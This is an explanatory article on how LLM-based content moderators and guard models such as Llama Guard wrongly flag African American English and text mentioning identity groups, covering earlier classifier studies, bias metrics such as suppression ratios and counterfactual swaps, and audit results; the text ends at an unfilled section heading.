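# Dialect and Identity Bias in Language-Model Moderators and Guard Models

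## What are language-model moderators, and how did earlier classifiers fail?

Content moderation means deciding, under a set of rules, whether text may stay on a website or pass into or out of a chatbot. People post far more than human reviewers can read, so platforms have long used software to score text and to remove, hide or queue for review whatever scores too high. For years that software was usually a toxicity classifier, a fairly small model trained on comments that people had labelled abusive or acceptable. Examples include Perspective API, a well-known service from Google's Jigsaw unit, and the open-source Detoxify models.

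Since 2023, large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, have taken over much of the work of content moderation. A language-model moderator is any system that uses such a model to decide whether text breaks a content policy. Earlier classifiers made mistakes that affected some groups more than others. They gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that contained an identity term, a word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They also flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) more often than tweets in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach. Flagging text that should stay up is called over-moderation, and it often affected the same people that rules against abuse exist to protect. Whether the newer systems make fewer of these mistakes depends partly on how they work.

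### Three designs

The simplest design is the prompted moderator, which needs no extra training. An operator takes a general-purpose model, writes a policy or a question into its prompt, adds the post and asks for a judgement. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 this way for comparison. GPT-4 returned a verdict without a probability score, so they could not compute the threshold-free accuracy measure they used for the other systems.

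A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on examples) to label prompts, replies or posts as safe or unsafe. The standard example is Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues built at Meta. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and took 13,997 user prompts from a dataset collected by Anthropic. Another Llama model wrote replies, and Meta's in-house red team, staff who probe models for weaknesses, labelled every prompt and reply. The team used three quarters of the data for training. Only 1,750 of the prompts fell under "Violence & Hate", which is few examples for learning to tell hateful speech from rough or unfamiliar speech.

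The third design is the moderation endpoint, a moderation model that a company runs as a service. For example, a developer sends text to OpenAI's Moderation API and gets back a probability and a yes or no for each category, plus an overall yes or no. As of 2023, the API had eleven categories and ran on a fine-tuned GPT model. Customers cannot rewrite the policy, a drawback that Inan and colleagues stressed when they argued for releasing a guard model that anyone could adapt. They also described the models behind the existing services as small and conventional, so endpoints were hard to distinguish from earlier classifiers at the time. Perspective is also a service, but it is not a large language model.

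Inan and colleagues compared these systems by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945, OpenAI's endpoint 0.764 and Perspective 0.728, but only Llama Guard was trained on Meta's policy. ToxicChat gives a fairer comparison because it is a set of real user prompts that none of the three had trained on. The scores there were 0.626, 0.588 and 0.532, in the same order. Both results are averages over all the text in a test set, so they can rise even when the remaining mistakes are concentrated in one dialect.

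### One post through Llama Guard

Suppose a forum uses Llama Guard 4, the 12-billion-parameter version documented in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, to check the comment "I ain't bothering nobody." The forum's software first builds a prompt, which opens by telling the model to check the user's messages for unsafe content under a policy. The prompt then lists the policy's fourteen categories, coded from S1 (Violent Crimes) to S14 (Code Interpreter Abuse). An operator can give only the category names or add a description to each.

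S10, Hate, is the most important category for dialect and identity. Its default description covers content that is hateful toward people because of protected characteristics, including race, religion, disability, sexual orientation and gender identity, and content that perpetuates negative stereotypes. It has no clause about quotation, self-description or dialect. The 2023 policy explicitly listed statements containing slurs as violations, with no exception based on who was speaking.

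The comment follows the policy, between plain-text markers that open and close a conversation. Meta designed the model to screen chatbots, so the forum's comment must be formatted as if a user had typed it to an assistant. The prompt ends with instructions to judge only the last user message, write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the text is unsafe, list the codes of the violated categories on the second.

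The model then generates its answer. For this comment, the correct output is the single word "safe". A false positive would be "unsafe" with, say, "S10" on the next line, and the format doesn't include a reason. In the original Llama Guard, each of the two words was a single token (the unit in which a language model produces text), so the probability of the first token can also serve as a score. Microsoft's catalogue page for the previous version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes how an operator can take the probability of "unsafe" and choose a threshold above which a post counts as a violation.

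Small changes to the prompt can change the verdict, as they should. In a worked example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The expected output is "safe" when the task line in the prompt specifies the user's message, but "unsafe" plus the code for criminal planning when it specifies the assistant's reply.

It is less clear how far the written policy controls the verdict. To make the model use the list of categories in its prompt, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the prompt in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". On OpenAI's test set, whose labels follow OpenAI's policy, Llama Guard then scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories plus descriptions and a few examples of each. Switching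 to OpenAI's categories alone thus raised the score by only 0.01. This could mean that the two policies overlap a good deal, or that the model relies mostly on what it learned in training.

### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a set of varieties of English with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, according to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic text from language models. Its speakers are mostly African Americans, though not all African Americans use it and some other people do. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias, lists African American Vernacular English and African American Language as other names linguists have used for it.

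Speakers can leave out the copula, the linking verb "is" or "are", so that SAE "She is at the library studying" becomes "She at the library studying". They can also use double negatives, as in "I ain't bothering nobody". An uninflected "be" marks something habitual, so "She be at the library" means that she is there regularly, even if she is somewhere else now. A reader who takes it for a clumsy "She is at the library" has misunderstood it. On social media, writers also spell words as they pronounce them, with "dat" for "that" or a final "-a" for "-er".

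*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study of the people who label toxic text, notes that both humans and AI models often mistake African American English (AAE) for obscene or toxic language, though the dialect has nothing to do with hostility. The study also cites earlier research in which non-speakers rated AAE as worse English. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) points out that AAE often signals a cultural identity for its speakers. Given this history, *Language (Technology) is Power* objects on moral grounds to toxicity systems that penalize AAE, because they lose accuracy and also repeat an old stigma against the people who speak it.

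### Two failures of the earlier classifiers

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) described the failure with identity terms in a classifier they had trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The researchers traced the problem to the training data, where certain words appeared mostly in insults, so the classifier had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments, and "queer" in 0.30% against 0.06%. "Muslim" was about twice as common in toxic comments as overall, while "atheist" was not overrepresented in them.

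To test the explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly, retrained the classifier and ran it on 77,000 artificial sentences in which only the identity term varied between versions. For each term, they measured the gap between its false positive rate (the share of acceptable sentences flagged) and the overall rate, then summed the gaps. The sum fell by about 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72. The bias therefore came from the contexts in which the terms appeared in the training data. The fix barely reduced accuracy on ordinary comments, but it removed only part of the bias and relied on a manually compiled list of 51 terms.

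In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that surface markers of African American English (AAE) correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, and that models trained on those datasets reproduced the correlation. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in AAE or by people who identified themselves as African American. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false positive rate on AAE of up to 46% from the same work. Sap and colleagues also found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect, so at least part of the perceived toxicity came from how people read the tweets.

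Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, asked how general the problem was. They took five collections of tweets that different teams had labelled for abuse, including one from an earlier Davidson project, and trained a simple classifier on each. They used classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases because they expected any bias to come from the data and wanted to keep out other sources.

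Davidson and colleagues took tweets in each dialect from a corpus of 59.2 million that Blodgett and colleagues had released in 2016. Blodgett's team had matched the location of tweets to census data, learned which words were associated with which neighbourhoods, and used this to estimate how much of each tweet's language was typical of Black or white Americans. Davidson and colleagues kept only users whose tweets averaged at least 80% language typical of one group. That left 1.1 million tweets that mostly represent AAE and 14.5 million that mostly represent SAE. From each set they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets and recorded how often each classifier applied its negative labels.

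| Dataset used for training | Label | AAE tweets flagged | SAE tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson's earlier project | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson's earlier project | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
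| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

All five classifiers flagged AAE tweets more often than the comparison tweets on at least one label. The only label applied less often to AAE tweets was racism in the Waseem and Hovy data, which the classifier rarely assigned to either group. Waseem had recruited feminist and anti-racist activists as annotators, hoping to get better labels, but the classifier trained on their labels still marked AAE tweets as sexist about twice as often as the comparison tweets.

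The classifiers may have flagged AAE tweets more often because those tweets contained more swear words. Davidson and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing only tweets that shared a keyword. One keyword was the n-word in its "-a" spelling, which African Americans typically use without malice. Among tweets with that word, most of the gaps shrank, and the gap for hate speech reversed slightly. But the classifier trained on Founta's data labelled 91% of the AAE tweets and 93% of the SAE tweets with the word as hate speech. Because the word is fifteen times as common in the AAE corpus, a classifier that treats it equally harshly in both dialects still penalises AAE writers far more. With the second keyword, "b*tch", the same classifier labelled AAE tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as SAE tweets, a wider gap than without any control.

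Davidson and colleagues admit a weakness in these ratios. Nobody had checked which of the sampled tweets were abusive, so the ratios compare rates of flagging, not rates of error. The words that Blodgett's model used to infer race may also overlap with the words that the classifiers treated as abusive, which could inflate the differences. However, the experiment by Sap and colleagues on annotators gives a reason to think that some of the extra flags were mistakes.

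### Does the older failure persist?

At least one popular classifier rates tweets in African American English (AAE) as more toxic than tweets in Standard American English (SAE). In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a freely available model trained on comments Jigsaw released for a public competition. The test used 10,000 tweets in each dialect from the Blodgett corpus, all with at least 80% confidence in the dialect label. The mean toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE. Ghimire reports a ratio of 1.8, though these means give nearly 1.9. On the label "identity hate", the means were 0.046 and 0.005, a ratio of about nine. The classifier flagged more AAE than SAE tweets at every threshold except at the extreme ends of the scale, so choosing a more lenient threshold would not have removed the gap.

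Ghimire's demonstration tool also shows that the same model still has the older identity-term problem. A sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a lady scored 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scored 0.90. A site that flags everything above 0.70 would flag only the second sentence.

The dialect result needs some caution because Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Some surely were not, so the reported false positive rates are really flagging rates, as in Davidson's study. Matched sentences such as the library pair above would isolate dialect better, but the benchmark did not use them. Other studies also link AAE to higher toxicity scores. *RealToxicityPrompts* found in 2020 that Perspective's toxicity score rose with the likelihood that a text was in AAE, although the correlations were weak (0.16 for the dataset's prompts and 0.21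 for their continuations). Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested Perspective and Detoxify models on YouTube comments, tweets and two sets of spoken interviews, and found that heavy use of AAE expressions could substantially raise a speaker's toxicity scores even when the subject was nearly the same.

### Why language models might do better, and why they might not

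Large language models may moderate better than earlier classifiers partly because they can use context. Davidson's classifiers had only counts of words and phrases of up to three words, so they could hardly separate an insult from a joke between friends that used the same vocabulary. A large language model processes the whole post, and the surrounding conversation if the operator supplies it. It can also take written instructions, which Perspective did not accept. An operator can state in the policy that a mention of a group is not an attack on it, or that nonstandard grammar is irrelevant.

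A model that can use context won't necessarily learn to do so. The classifier in Dixon's study was a neural network of a type that can represent context, but it still overgeneralised from "gay" because its training data had too few harmless examples for it to learn the distinction. Language models also learn from internet text and human labels, which may carry the same associations, and Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard's judgement is limited by what its training data covered. Some relevant information can't be recovered from the text at all. Davidson and colleagues argued that whether the n-word is an insult depends on who says it to whom, but Llama Guard's template has no field for the author's identity or the community's norms.

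### Who uses them in 2026

Meta is the largest documented case. In June, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had replaced about half of the company's requests for human moderation in 2025, and that Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta trains these models on past decisions by its human reviewers, and it recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. Meta's public statements describe a more gradual rollout. In March, Meta (2026) said it would deploy more advanced AI enforcement "over the next few years", and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describe deployment as just beginning.

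Employees told the Guardian in November that the system also combines large language models with older filtering and classification algorithms, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). An outsider who sees a post disappear therefore can't tell which kind of model misjudged it.

Meta says that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more real violations. But in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports staff complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta's figures come from internal tests that have not been independently verified, and Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no account of what counted as an error or which languages the tests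 covered. The figures therefore don't show how the systems handle AAE or identity terms. People still write the policies and, according to Meta, make the hardest decisions, such as final rulings on appeals over disabled accounts.

Guard models mostly run inside AI products, where they screen what users type and what the assistant replies. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* offers Llama Guard 4 to developers for this purpose, and Microsoft lists Llama Guard 3 in its model catalogue. These listings don't show how widely the models are used. Older versions remain in circulation. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a software wrapper that supports version 3 and deliberately leaves out version 4.

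Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, and the cut-off for new access requests is February 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has shrunk, and it offers no direct help with migration. On the support forum of Discourse, a program that runs many online communities, users of the Perspective plug-in asked what to do next. Replies in *Discourse Google Perspective API* pointed them to a feature that uses a language model to triage posts, with instructions each community can adapt.

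## How is bias in a moderator measured?

A forum that replaces Perspective with a language model needs to know whether the new moderator makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Testers can collect harmless posts and compare how often the moderator flags them for each group. They can also change only the group a post names or the dialect it is written in, and see whether the verdict changes. The two methods can produce different results for the same moderator.

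### Error rates for each group

Most tests start with the false positive rate (FPR). For a group g, it is:

FPR(g) = flagged harmless posts of group g ÷ all harmless posts of group g

Depending on the test, a group's posts may be posts about it, by its members or in its dialect. The rate leaves out posts that deserve removal, because a group that attracts a lot of abuse appears in many of them, and a moderator that rightly flags them would look biased. However, a moderator that flags nothing gets a perfect rate of zero, so testers also need to check for under-moderation, which means passing text that should be flagged.

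There are two simple ways to compare rates. Dixon and colleagues subtracted the overall rate from the rate for each identity term. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, divided instead, which gives the suppression ratio:

Suppression ratio(g) = FPR(g) ÷ FPR(whole dataset)

A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio of 2 means that the moderator wrongly flags the group's posts at twice the overall rate.

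Suppose a forum tries two moderators on 10,000 harmless posts, 1,000 of which are about one group. Moderator A flags 400 posts, including 100 about the group. Moderator B flags 4,000, including 460 about the group.

| | Moderator A | Moderator B |
|---|---|---|
| All harmless posts flagged | 4% | 40% |
| Harmless posts about the group flagged | 10% | 46% |
| Difference | 6 points | 6 points |
| Suppression ratio | 2.5 | 1.15 |

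The difference better shows how many extra posts the group loses. Either moderator wrongly flags six more of every hundred posts about the group than of every hundred posts overall. The ratio is more useful when errors are rare. If a moderator flagged 0.1% of all harmless posts and 1% of those about the group, the difference would be under one percentage point, but the group would face ten times the overall rate. Proebsting and colleagues prefer the ratio partly for this reason and partly because dividing by the overall rate lets them compare strict and lenient services.

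A forum that looked only at the ratio would choose Moderator B, which flags nearly half of the group's harmless posts. The ratio also depends on whether one counts the posts that are flagged or the posts that get through. The share of the group's posts that get through is 0.94 times the overall share with Moderator A (90% against 96%) and 0.90 times with Moderator B (54% against 60%), so B is the less equal of the two by this count. Publishing the underlying rates along with any summary is safest.

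*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* compared several ways of reducing bias in a classifier, using tweets from users who had reported their own race. One method lowered the share of tweets flagged from 12.61% to 11.67% for African American users and from 7.24% to 6.36% for white users. The disparity shrank slightly when measured as a difference, from 5.37 to 5.31 percentage points, but grew when measured as a ratio, from 1.74 to 1.84.

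Another quirk of the suppression ratio is that the overall rate includes the group's own posts. In the example, Moderator A flags 300 of the 9,000 posts that aren't about the group, or 3.3%. The group's rate is three times that, but the suppression ratio is only 2.5. If a group accounts for half of the harmless posts in a test, its ratio can't exceed 2, however biased the moderator is. For a test with equal numbers of AAE and SAE posts, it is clearer to divide one dialect's rate by the other's, as Davidson and colleagues did.

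The overall rate also limits the ratio, since no group can have more than 100% of its posts flagged. Readers can use this limit to catch mistakes in published figures. Proebsting and colleagues give an overall false positive rate of 0.6 for Anthropic's Claude on older comment datasets, and a highest suppression ratio of 1.97. Together these would mean Claude flagged 118% of one group's harmless posts, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

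Small samples can produce extreme ratios. The largest ratio that Proebsting and colleagues report, 78.0, comes from one wrongly flagged synopsis among 64 harmless ones for television episodes tagged as Christian. One error produced such a large ratio because the dataset's overall rate was only about 0.02%. They resampled their data 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in their combined results. For text about white people in their generative-AI datasets, OpenAI's endpoint had a ratio of 1.75, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.98, so the true ratio could be on either side of parity.

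Finally, researchers have to decide which posts belong to which group. Proebsting and colleagues tagged several datasets by searching for slurs, slang and neutral terms, and checked the method against comments that people had tagged by hand. It was between 93% and 99.8% accurate, depending on the group. The highest figure, for straight people, is weak evidence that the method works, because only 1,428 of the 445,293 hand-tagged comments were about them. A program that never used the "straight" tag would have been right 99.7% of the time.

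### Scores and thresholds

Some services return a score instead of a verdict, so Proebsting and colleagues also defined a suppression ratio for scores. They took the highest category score for each acceptable text, found the median for the group and divided it by the median for all acceptable texts:

Median-score ratio(g) = median top score for group g ÷ median top score for all acceptable texts

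This measure needs no threshold, and a few extreme scores barely affect it. But it describes a typical harmless post, which usually scores too low to be removed. A group whose median is 0.02 when the overall median is 0.01 has a ratio of 2, even if no posts are removed.

The score ratio and the flag ratio can indicate bias in opposite directions. On the older comment datasets, harmless text about non-white people had a score ratio of 0.55 with OpenAI's endpoint but a flag ratio of 1.35. The typical comment in this group scored lower than the typical comment overall, yet a larger share of the group's comments crossed a threshold. If a platform acts on the flags, the flag ratio better reflects what users experience. The score ratio is more useful as an early warning before a platform has chosen a threshold.

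Scores from different categories may not be comparable either. Proebsting and colleagues ran their datasets through OpenAI's endpoint and inferred that it flagged threatening hate at a score of about 0.11 but graphic violence only at about 0.71. A score of 0.3 would therefore be flagged for threatening hate but fall well below the threshold for graphic violence. They divided each score by its category's threshold before comparing groups, so that any result above 1 meant a flag.

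The threshold also affects comparisons between moderators. Moderators A and B could be the same model with a high threshold and a low one. As the threshold falls, the model flags more of everything, and the ratio of the two groups' flag rates approaches 1 as both rates approach 100%. A fair comparison requires setting the thresholds so that both moderators catch the same share of real violations, or plotting the group rates at every threshold, as Ghimire did for toxic-bert. This is harder with a prompted moderator that returns only a verdict, because the wording of the policy acts as the threshold and nobody can adjust it by a known amount.

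### Swapping the identity term

Rates for different groups come from different posts, which may differ in much more than the group they mention. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) proposed changing only the identity term. Its baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. A classifier has counterfactual token fairness if such swaps never change its score by more than a small, fixed amount.

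To measure how far a classifier falls short, Garg and colleagues took each text x that contained a term from their list and made a new version x′ for every other term on the list. If f(x) is the score for a text, the gap is:

Gap(x) = mean of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the new versions

They then averaged the gap over all the texts. For the two sentences above, the gap is 0.96.

The flip rate applies the same idea to verdicts, so it works for moderators that return no score:

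Flip rate = pairs with different verdicts ÷ all pairs

A large change in score doesn't always flip the verdict. The scores for Ghimire's "Christian guy" and "Muslim guy" sentences differed by 0.22, which flips the verdict at a threshold of 0.70 but not at 0.50 or 0.95.

Neither the gap nor the flip rate shows who is disadvantaged, because both ignore the direction of the change. Suppose testers have 200 harmless posts, each in an AAE and an SAE version, and the moderator gives different verdicts on 20 pairs. The flip rate is 10%. If the moderator flagged only the AAE version in 18 pairs and only the SAE version in two, it flagged AAE more often by 16 posts in 200, or 8 percentage points. The reverse split would disadvantage SAE writers by the same amount. With a split of ten and ten, the verdicts would be inconsistent, but the moderator would have treated the two dialects equally on average.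 Testers should therefore publish the number of flips in each direction. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired yes-or-no results, uses these counts to estimate whether the imbalance could be due to chance.

Garg and colleagues point out that treating groups equally when identity terms are swapped doesn't guarantee equal error rates. A moderator could ignore identity terms but flag every mention of a wheelchair. Swapping "disabled" for another term would never change its decision, yet the moderator would wrongly flag far more posts about disabled people. Conversely, a moderator might classify every post in a dataset correctly but fail on swapped sentences, because the dataset mentions each group only in certain contexts.

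People can also disagree about which swaps should leave the verdict unchanged. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". People often use "gay" as an insult online, so a moderator that treats the two sentences differently may be right, and forcing it to treat them alike could harm the more vulnerable group. To reduce this problem, Garg and colleagues concentrated on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, because a comment that is harmless when it mentions one group will probably be harmless when it mentions most others.

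Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, take a stricter view of hostile text. They argue that a fair model should find "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" equally hateful, because the sentences have the same structure and level of negativity. That is reasonable if the policy protects every nationality equally, but different verdicts would be correct under a policy that gives more weight to attacks on minorities. The dispute matters less for tests of over-moderation because harmless sentences rarely raise it.

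Automatic swaps can also produce sentences that nobody would write. One method that Bauer and colleagues tried changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young", even though it discarded any swap that the language model GPT-2 rated less probable than the original sentence. Another changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina". Some swaps broke Dutch grammar because Dutch adjectives change their endings to fit the noun. A moderator that reacts to "speak Latina" may be reacting to the nonsense rather than to the identity term. Templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE", which Garg and colleagues also used, avoid most of these errors, but they don't resemble ordinary posts.

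### Obtaining text in African American English

Dialect is harder to isolate than an identity term because it affects grammar, spelling and vocabulary throughout a post. Researchers have obtained AAE text in three main ways.

Naturally occurring posts contain the dialect as people use it. But AAE and SAE posts from social media also differ in topic, swearing and how many are abusive, and any of these differences could explain a gap in flagging. The dialect labels are also usually guesses, often from Blodgett's model. For one test, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* instead used tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. A person's race doesn't establish which dialect a tweet is in, and the comparison assumed that people of all races were equally likely to write toxic tweets.

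Rule-based conversion programs such as Multi-VALUE apply known grammatical rules to an SAE sentence, for example by deleting the linking verb. The topic stays fixed and the researcher knows exactly what changed, so they can test one feature at a time. But the result may have the grammar of AAE with the vocabulary and subject matter of an SAE writer, and perhaps more dialect features in one sentence than a speaker would use. The moderator may then be reacting to odd text rather than to the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), an audit of six open-weight language models, cites evidence that artificial AAE leads researchers to underestimate the effects of the real dialect. Finding no bias with converted sentences is therefore only weak evidence that a moderator is fair to AAE speakers.

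The third method is to have a language model rewrite text from one dialect into the other. The output is usually fluent, but the model may also change the tone or meaning. When *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets, the model turned "if I forget about yo ass" into "if I forget about you". A moderator that flags only the first version could be reacting to the word "ass" rather than to the dialect. The paper warned against using this method to build large paired datasets, partly because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE.

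Paying people to rewrite the text is slower but gives better pairs. The existing sets are small, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. One has 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE versions written by crowdworkers, and another has 346 AAE texts with counterparts written by AAE speakers.

### Why a paraphrase is needed as a control

Language models sometimes change their verdict when a text is reworded, even if the dialect stays the same. Testers therefore need a control, which is a paraphrase of the Standard American English (SAE) text that is also in SAE. If 12% of verdicts flip between SAE and African American English (AAE), but 9% also flip between two SAE versions, dialect accounts for only about three percentage points of the 12. The paraphrase should change about as many words as the dialect version does, because a control that changes only one word will make the effect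 of dialect look too large.

For a related check, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used a Gemini model to translate 17,479 tweets from Blodgett's corpus into SAE and then back into AAE. The six language models under test then labelled the sentiment of all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. The share of tweets whose original and SAE versions got different labels ranged from 15% for Gemma-3 to 53% for Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3.1-70B was also inconsistent within AAE. On 19% of the tweets, it gave the original and the SAE version the same label and the back-translated AAE version a different one.

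To separate the effect of dialect from this instability, the team looked only at tweets where a model gave both AAE versions the same label and native speakers had judged the back-translation natural. The disagreement between AAE and SAE fell only slightly, to between 13% and 48% depending on the model. This suggests that dialect caused most of the label changes, at least for sentiment. However, the translator might have softened the tone of the SAE text, which could also have changed the labels. Adding an SAE paraphrase would show how much the models change their labels when the wording changes but the dialect stays the same.

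### When the reference labels are biased

The accuracy of a false positive rate depends on the labels that define which posts are harmless. The experiment by Sap and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that annotators often misread AAE as offensive. If a moderator shares this bias and is tested against those annotators' labels, it will look fairer than it is.

Suppose the group's 1,000 harmless posts in the earlier example are in AAE, and annotators wrongly label 60 of them abusive. Moderator A was trained on similar labels and flags the same 60. Those posts no longer count as harmless, so its measured rate for AAE falls from 100 in 1,000 to 40 in 940, or 4.3%. The measured overall rate falls to 340 in 9,940, or 3.4%. The suppression ratio drops from 2.5 to about 1.2, though the moderator hasn't changed. A fairer moderator that passed all 60 posts would be scored as missing 60 violations.

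*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* estimated how common such errors are in Founta's dataset of tweets. It took 8,260 AAE tweets that annotators had labelled toxic and used GPT-3 to translate them into SAE. A classifier judged 954 of the translations (12%) non-toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of those 954 tweets and agreed on average with 84% of the non-toxic labels. The 12% is a rough figure, since GPT-3 sometimes removed swear words along with the dialect. Still, the study concluded that scores on the original test labels were "not fully reliable", because a model could do well on them by reproducing the annotators' bias.

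As one remedy, the same study recommends recruiting AAE speakers as annotators. Another is to use labels that don't depend on annotators reading the text. Proebsting and colleagues treated plot summaries as acceptable if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for teenagers. This keeps annotators' views of dialect and identity from affecting the labels, but films about different groups have different plots. If the films tagged as being about men contain more shootings, a moderator that is strict about violence will seem biased against men.

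Paired tests rely less on labels because they assume only that both versions of a post deserve the same verdict. But when a moderator flags the AAE version and passes the SAE one, the test can't show whether the moderator flagged a harmless post or missed an abusive one. Someone who understands both dialects has to read the pair to find out.

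## Do guard models wrongly flag harmless text about identity groups?

Guard models wrongly flag harmless text about some identity groups more often than harmless text in general. These mistakes are harder to attribute to the group itself, because texts about different groups also differ in subject and tone. Most of the evidence comes from two audits. Proebsting and colleagues compared Llama Guard with four other moderation systems, mainly on online comments. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran Llama Guard 3 and two other guard models on sentences from web pages.

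### Five systems and nine groups

Proebsting and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation service, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard and Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. They prompted Claude to act as a moderator, using Anthropic's published sample instructions to block explicit sexual content, harmful misinformation, conspiracy theories, and anything promoting violence, illegal activities or hate speech. Llama Guard ran on the hosting service OctoAI with a six-category policy that banned demeaning people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability but allowed discussion of hate and discrimination.

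The larger collection, which the team calls traditional data, had 543,859 short texts. Most (445,293) were hand-tagged online comments from Jigsaw, and the rest were tweets, posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront and artificial test sentences. The smaller collection had 23,722 texts, drawn from OpenAI's moderation test set, film plots and synopses of television episodes. The team calls this generative-AI data because it resembles the stories people might write with an AI system, but human contributors to Wikipedia and film databases wrote the plots and synopses.

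Each text could carry tags for any of nine groups. A tag describes what a text is about, so a comment tagged "white" could have been written by anyone. The tags are also broad. "Non-Christian" covers Muslims, Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Buddhists and others, so the results can't show whether text about Muslims fares worse than text about Jews.

Llama Guard, OpenAI's endpoint and Claude all returned yes-or-no verdicts, which makes their suppression ratios (where 1 means parity) comparable.

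| Group | Llama Guard, traditional | OpenAI, traditional | Claude, traditional | Llama Guard, generative-AI | OpenAI, generative-AI | Claude, generative-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian | 2.05 | 2.19 | 1.80 | 2.35 | 4.35 | 2.26 |
| Christian | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.51 | 1.13 |
| Non-white | 2.27 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 2.95 | 1.53 |
| White | 2.33 | 2.04 | 1.97 | 0.48 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
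| LGBT | 1.42 | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.64 | 1.32 |
| Straight | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.98 | 0.71 |
| Women | 1.41 | 1.65 | 1.47 | 0.51 | 2.95 | 1.46 |
| Men | 1.33 | 1.59 | 1.35 | 1.49 | 5.05 | 2.96 |
| Disability | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 2.88 | 1.28 |

On the traditional data, Llama Guard and OpenAI's endpoint each flagged about 20% of the texts that the datasets labelled acceptable. But Llama Guard flagged about 47% of the acceptable texts about white people, and OpenAI's endpoint flagged 44% of those about non-Christians (12,880 of 29,117).

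Claude was stricter still. According to the counts in the appendix, it flagged 12,407 of the 19,574 acceptable comments about white people in the large Jigsaw collection, or 63%. The ratio for that collection was 1.96, so the overall rate must have been about 32%. The reported overall rate of 0.6, one of the two incompatible figures mentioned earlier, is probably the rate for text about white people, printed in the wrong place.

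### Why text about white people has a high ratio

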